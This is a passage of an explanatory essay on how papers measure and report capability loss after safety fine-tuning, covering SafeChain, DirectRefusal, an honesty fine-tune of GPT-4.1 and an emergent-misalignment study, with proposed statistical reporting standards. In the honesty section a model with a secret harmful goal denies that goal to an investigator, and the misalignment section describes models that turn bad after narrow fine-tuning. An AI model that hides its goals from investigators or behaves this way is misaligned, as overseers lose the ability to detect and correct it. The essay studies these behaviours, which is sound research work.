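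R1-8B's score on MATH-500 is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim. It fell by 3.4 points, or 17 problems, after SafeChain training.

### Safety Tax: the reply

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three larger reasoning models, all based on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 SafeChain examples. They concluded that fine-tuning on SafeChain does reduce reasoning ability. In separate runs they used 1,000 examples of their own, called DirectRefusal, in which the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows.

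The damage from DirectRefusal is obvious without a statistical test. The main model, s1.1-32B, fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent on MATH-500, well below the 65.2 per cent that the Qwen model scored before any reasoning training.

Training on SafeChain data did less harm. The number of questions s1.1-32B answered correctly fell from 12 to 9 on AIME, from 116 to 102 out of 198 on GPQA, and from 458 to 437 on MATH-500. Huang and colleagues report an average loss of 7.1 points, but they weight each benchmark equally, so nearly half of that loss comes from three AIME questions, which are weak evidence on their own.

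Neither paper gives confidence intervals or item-by-item results, so a reader has to assume what share of the items changed score. The next table shows the 90 per cent intervals for the loss on the longer benchmarks if that share was 10 or 20 per cent. Negative numbers are gains.

| Model and source | Benchmark | Net items lost | Loss (points) | Interval at 10% discordance | Interval at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
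| R1-7B, Jiang and colleagues | MATH-500 | −1 | −0.2 | −2.5 to 2.1 | −3.5 to 3.1 |
| R1-8B, Jiang and colleagues | MATH-500 | 17 | 3.4 | 1.1 to 5.7 | 0.1 to 6.7 |
| R1-7B, Jiang and colleagues | GSM8K | 20 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| R1-8B, Jiang and colleagues | GSM8K | 0 | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| s1.1-32B, Huang and colleagues | MATH-500 | 21 | 4.2 | 1.9 to 6.5 | 0.9 to 7.5 |
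| s1.1-32B, Huang and colleagues | GPQA | 14 | 7.1 | 3.5 to 10.7 | 1.9 to 12.2 |
| LIMO-32B, Huang and colleagues | GPQA | 16 | 8.1 | 4.5 to 11.7 | 2.9 to 13.2 |
| DeepSeek 32B, Huang and colleagues | GPQA | 2 | 1.0 | −2.7 to 4.7 | −4.2 to 6.2 |

The s1.1-32B checkpoint very probably did get worse. Its loss on MATH-500 is significant however many answers changed between right and wrong. The model got only 42 problems wrong before fine-tuning, so it can have gained at most 42 and lost at most 63, and even then the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. Its GPQA loss is also significant unless more than about 30 per cent of the questions changed score.

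The two papers report similar losses on MATH-500, 3.4 points for R1-8B in one and 4.2 points for s1.1-32B in the other, but one team called the result preservation and the other called it degradation. Neither team had declared how large a loss would matter. With a margin of five points, R1-8B and s1.1-32B would both fail a non-inferiority test at either level of discordance in the table, while R1-7B would pass.

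The experiments also differed in their training data, which may have affected the results. Jiang and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples from four categories of request, whereas Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples from one category, plainly harmful requests. The closest match to the original experiment is the DeepSeek 32B model, which belongs to the same family as R1-7B and R1-8B. Its GPQA score fell by only two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because the SafeChain answers came from a related model. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. s1.1-32B lost six points more, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points if 20 per cent of the questions changed score.

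LIMO-32B does not fit the idea of a safety tax well. After SafeChain training, it got 16 fewer GPQA questions right, yet its share of harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Since the model became no safer, the lost capability may be due to narrow fine-tuning in general rather than safety training in particular. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 harmless examples of similar length would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

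The papers show that training on SafeChain data can lower a model's score by several points and that the drop probably varies between models. They can't show the average drop, because both report a single result for each combination of model and data. Huang and colleagues also caution that safety training by reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

### "No significant change" in GPT-4.1

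Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to be more honest under questioning. In each of their 770 two-turn training examples, the model answers a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. As they had hoped, this habit carried over to a more serious setting, in which the model has secret instructions to pursue a harmful goal and an investigator asks about them. The original model always denied having a hidden goal, while the fine-tuned one nearly always admitted it.

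Training a model to give wrong answers could make it less capable, so Li and colleagues tested both versions on GPQA Diamond, the 30 AIME questions from 2025 and 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. They found no significant change on any of the three and present the scores as bar charts with standard errors.

Overlapping error bars are easy to misread, partly because they can show either one standard error or a 95 per cent interval. If both models score about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, bars of one standard error overlap when the scores are within 6.5 points of each other, and 95 per cent intervals overlap when they are within 13. A significance test that ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions requires a difference of about nine points on this benchmark and 23 on AIME, so a paper could have reported a large loss on either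 as no significant change.

Humanity's Last Exam has more questions, but when scores are close to zero, the same kind of test can still fail to detect a large loss. If a model's score fell from 5 to 3.3 per cent of the 1,000 questions, the drop would not be statistically significant, even though the model would have lost a third of its correct answers.

Scores also depend on the prompt. The fine-tuned model often gave short answers without reasoning, probably because its training answers were so brief, and this lowered its scores. When Li and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its scores returned to the original model's level. The model evidently still had the ability, but a user who didn't ask for reasoning would have got worse answers. Shi and colleagues saw a similar shift to terse answers after training on short ones.

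In another test, Li and colleagues did find a clear loss. They wrote 247 prompts in which a user's request conflicts with the instructions of the company that deploys the model, such as an instruction never to reveal a personal opinion. GPT-4.1 followed the company's instructions 72 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 61 per cent after. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the loss is roughly 3 to 19 points. They traced the loss to the false answers in the training data, since a version trained only on the admissions kept a high rate of compliance. Whether this is a lost capability or a changed inclination is debatable, but either would matter to a company that relies on such instructions.

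The paper describes the damage to capability as minor, which is more cautious than claiming no loss. It also offers a way to avoid needing the claim. A developer can keep using the unchanged model for ordinary work, so that any loss of capability doesn't affect that work, and use the fine-tuned copy only to answer the investigator's questions about what the unchanged model did. The copy was somewhat less reliable in this role when asked directly whether it had a hidden goal, and its score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

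### A fixed limit on the measured loss

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) set a numerical limit for capability loss. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. This is the opposite of safety training, but it requires a similar capability check because a model that has only become less competent can look badly behaved. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and flagged a result as doubtful if misalignment rose while capability fell by more than five points. They measured the change in capability as the average change on 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 instruction-following tasks from IFEval.

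Ministral-3-14B showed the most misalignment of the eight models, but its capability had also fallen by an average of 6.7 points over the 13 data sets. Domingues and colleagues therefore caution that part of its misalignment score may reflect lost ability.

Passing the same rule would be weak evidence of no important loss, because the rule uses only the measured loss, as Bonás and colleagues' rule for tool use did. A stricter cut-off would fix this. If 10 per cent of the items change score, the average of the three changes has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a measured loss below 3.1 points would demonstrate non-inferiority with a five-point margin. If 20 per cent change score, the measured loss would have to be below 2.3 points.

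Because the rule averages three benchmarks, one of them can fall by 15 points without raising the flag if the other two don't change. Domingues and colleagues also exclude a benchmark from the average when its subject matches the training data. Training on misaligned mathematics answers lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points, averaged over the models, but the rule left out this loss, and the other two benchmarks hardly changed. The exclusion makes sense because they are studying behaviour outside the subject of the training. But a developer who wanted to show that fine-tuning had reduced no capability would have to count that loss, and would probably look for it first.

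One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, kept its capability, with an average change of +0.2 points, but its misalignment didn't change either. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the small sets of added weights they trained had little effect on this model's unusual architecture. Fine-tuning that barely changes a model can easily preserve its capabilities. A paper on safety training should therefore show the gain in safety and the preserved capability in the same checkpoint, at the same training strength.

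### What an audit of compression claims found

No comparable audit of safety-training papers seems to exist, but Singh's audit of compression claims gives an idea of what one might look for. Singh found no margins declared in advance. Singh fixed the procedure before analysing any claims, and took the claims from papers on compression methods, model cards for released models, and software vendors' documentation. Seventeen claims qualified at first, but one supposed quotation turned out to come from a table cell rather than a sentence, which left 16.

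Ten of the 16 sources described the difference only in words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but always a measured result, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept. No source released item-by-item results for the tasks in its claim, though three released them for other tasks. Five gave too little information for any calculation, in some cases because the main evidence was a chart without numbers.

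Many of the evaluations were fairly large. Of the 11 claims that Singh could assess, ten used enough items to test for a two-point margin under Singh's formula, even at a high discordance rate. The exception was the paper on GPTQ, a compression method, which used 1,838 items when the formula requires 2,010 at the typical discordance rate. This assessment is somewhat generous, because the formula understates the number of items needed for two-sided equivalence and Singh pooled all the benchmarks behind each claim. More importantly, having enough items doesn't show that a model would pass the test. None of the sources ran it, and readers cannot run it without the item-by-item results.

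The number of evaluations that the audit found too small also depended heavily on the margin. Singh first used a margin of two points for every claim and found one. Singh then used the largest change that each source had measured as that source's margin, and the number rose to five. A later correction lowered it to four, but Singh withdrew that figure ten days later because no one had adopted those measured changes as a standard.

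The proportions can't be carried over to safety training, since they come from only 16 sources in another field. The missing margins are familiar, though: neither side of the SafeChain dispute declared one. Singh's proposed standard for reports carries over better, and Singh explicitly extends it to comparisons between checkpoints. It has five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired test at that margin.
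3. Report the discordance beside the net change.
4. State the number of items used and the number required.
5. Release the item-by-item results.

Singh applies the standard to a comparison of two compressed versions of a Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. A report in the usual style would give only the two scores, 74.28 and 73.70 per cent. Under the standard, it would add that 17.7 per cent of the items changed score, and that at this rate a two-point margin requires 2,730 items. A reader could then see that the evaluation was too small to support a claim of equivalence. These figures all come from the original run, and the item-by-item results for a benchmark of a few thousand items take only a few megabytes to store.

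These five lines aren't enough to support a claim about fine-tuning. They don't require repeated training, although Singh's experiment shows why they should. It compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. Both methods use a sample of text to determine how to compress the model, and Singh repeated the comparison with five random samples from the same source. In five of the eight combinations, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher. The standard also doesn't address whether a benchmark could have revealed a loss, or whether it tests the skills the claim covers. The SafeChain paper could have followed all five lines on HumanEval and still reported a misleading gain in programming.

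### Comparisons with the previous model

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. If the card compares capabilities only with those of the previous model, readers cannot see the effect of safety training. Suppose the previous model scored 70 per cent on a benchmark and the new one scored 80 before safety training and 75 after. The card would show a gain of five points but not the five points lost in safety training. The new model may also have more parameters, better data or more reasoning time than the old one, and any of these could raise its score by more than safety training lowered it.

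Such a card helps a customer decide whether to switch. With a margin and enough items, it could show that the new model is at least as good as the old one at the tasks tested, which is different from showing that safety training did not reduce the model's capabilities.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF, which was the right kind of comparison for the question, although the exams were short. But comparing against a model that has had no fine-tuning mixes the effects of safety training with those of learning to follow instructions. It would be cleaner to train two versions from the same checkpoint with the same settings, one with the safety data and one without.

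Domingues and colleagues used a similar design in reverse. For 12 of their 13 harmful data sets, they trained a second version of each model on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, using the same settings and random seed. The models trained on harmful answers lost 1.4 points of capability on average, while those trained on well-behaved answers gained 0.1. This difference of 1.5 points probably comes from the content of the answers. A similar comparison for safety training could use a second version trained on the same number of ordinary requests and answers.

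A second full fine-tune of a frontier model may cost too much to do just for this comparison. A developer could run the comparison on a smaller model from the same family, or train two versions only for the stage that introduces the safety data. Either would be more informative about the alignment tax than more scores for the predecessor.

### The developers' case for lighter evidence

A laboratory could reply that these standards suit a paper with two or three benchmarks, but not a laboratory with much other evidence. It may run dozens of public tests, keep private ones that resemble its customers' work, and monitor the model's performance after release. If none of these shows a problem, a formal test on one small benchmark may seem unnecessary.

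Broad suites help because their results can be pooled. If a laboratory runs ten benchmarks of 200 items each and 10 per cent of the items change score, the pooled result can support a margin of about 1.8 points, compared with about 5.6 points for each benchmark alone. The laboratory could therefore have good evidence that the average loss is small, but quite weak evidence about programming or any other single skill.

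Private tests can be closer to real use than public ones, but outsiders have to take the results on trust. A laboratory can reduce this problem without revealing any questions by publishing four counts for each benchmark: the items both versions got right, those both got wrong, those only the original got right, and those only the fine-tuned version got right. If the items are independent, a reader can use these counts to calculate a confidence interval for the change in accuracy and apply a stricter margin.

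Monitoring covers what people actually do with the model, and user reports have revealed losses that tests missed, as with Claude in 2025 and 2026. But monitoring works best for common tasks. Suppose a laboratory randomly gives users the old or the new version and 80 per cent of conversations succeed. It needs about 20,000 rated conversations with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point drop. If only one conversation in a thousand requires a particular skill, detecting the same drop in that skill takes about 20 million conversations with each version. Monitoring also starts after release, so a laboratory can use it to support a promise to find and repair losses, but not a claim in a system card that there were none. Researchers who publish a method usually have no users to monitor.

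The laboratories' best argument is that a company that discovers a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to wait for results on thousands of benchmark items before it releases a safer model, because delaying the repair could do more harm than a small loss of capability. This is a good reason to release the model on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't require the company to claim that capabilities are unchanged. The company can publish the measured loss with its uncertainty interval and say that it judged the risk worth taking.
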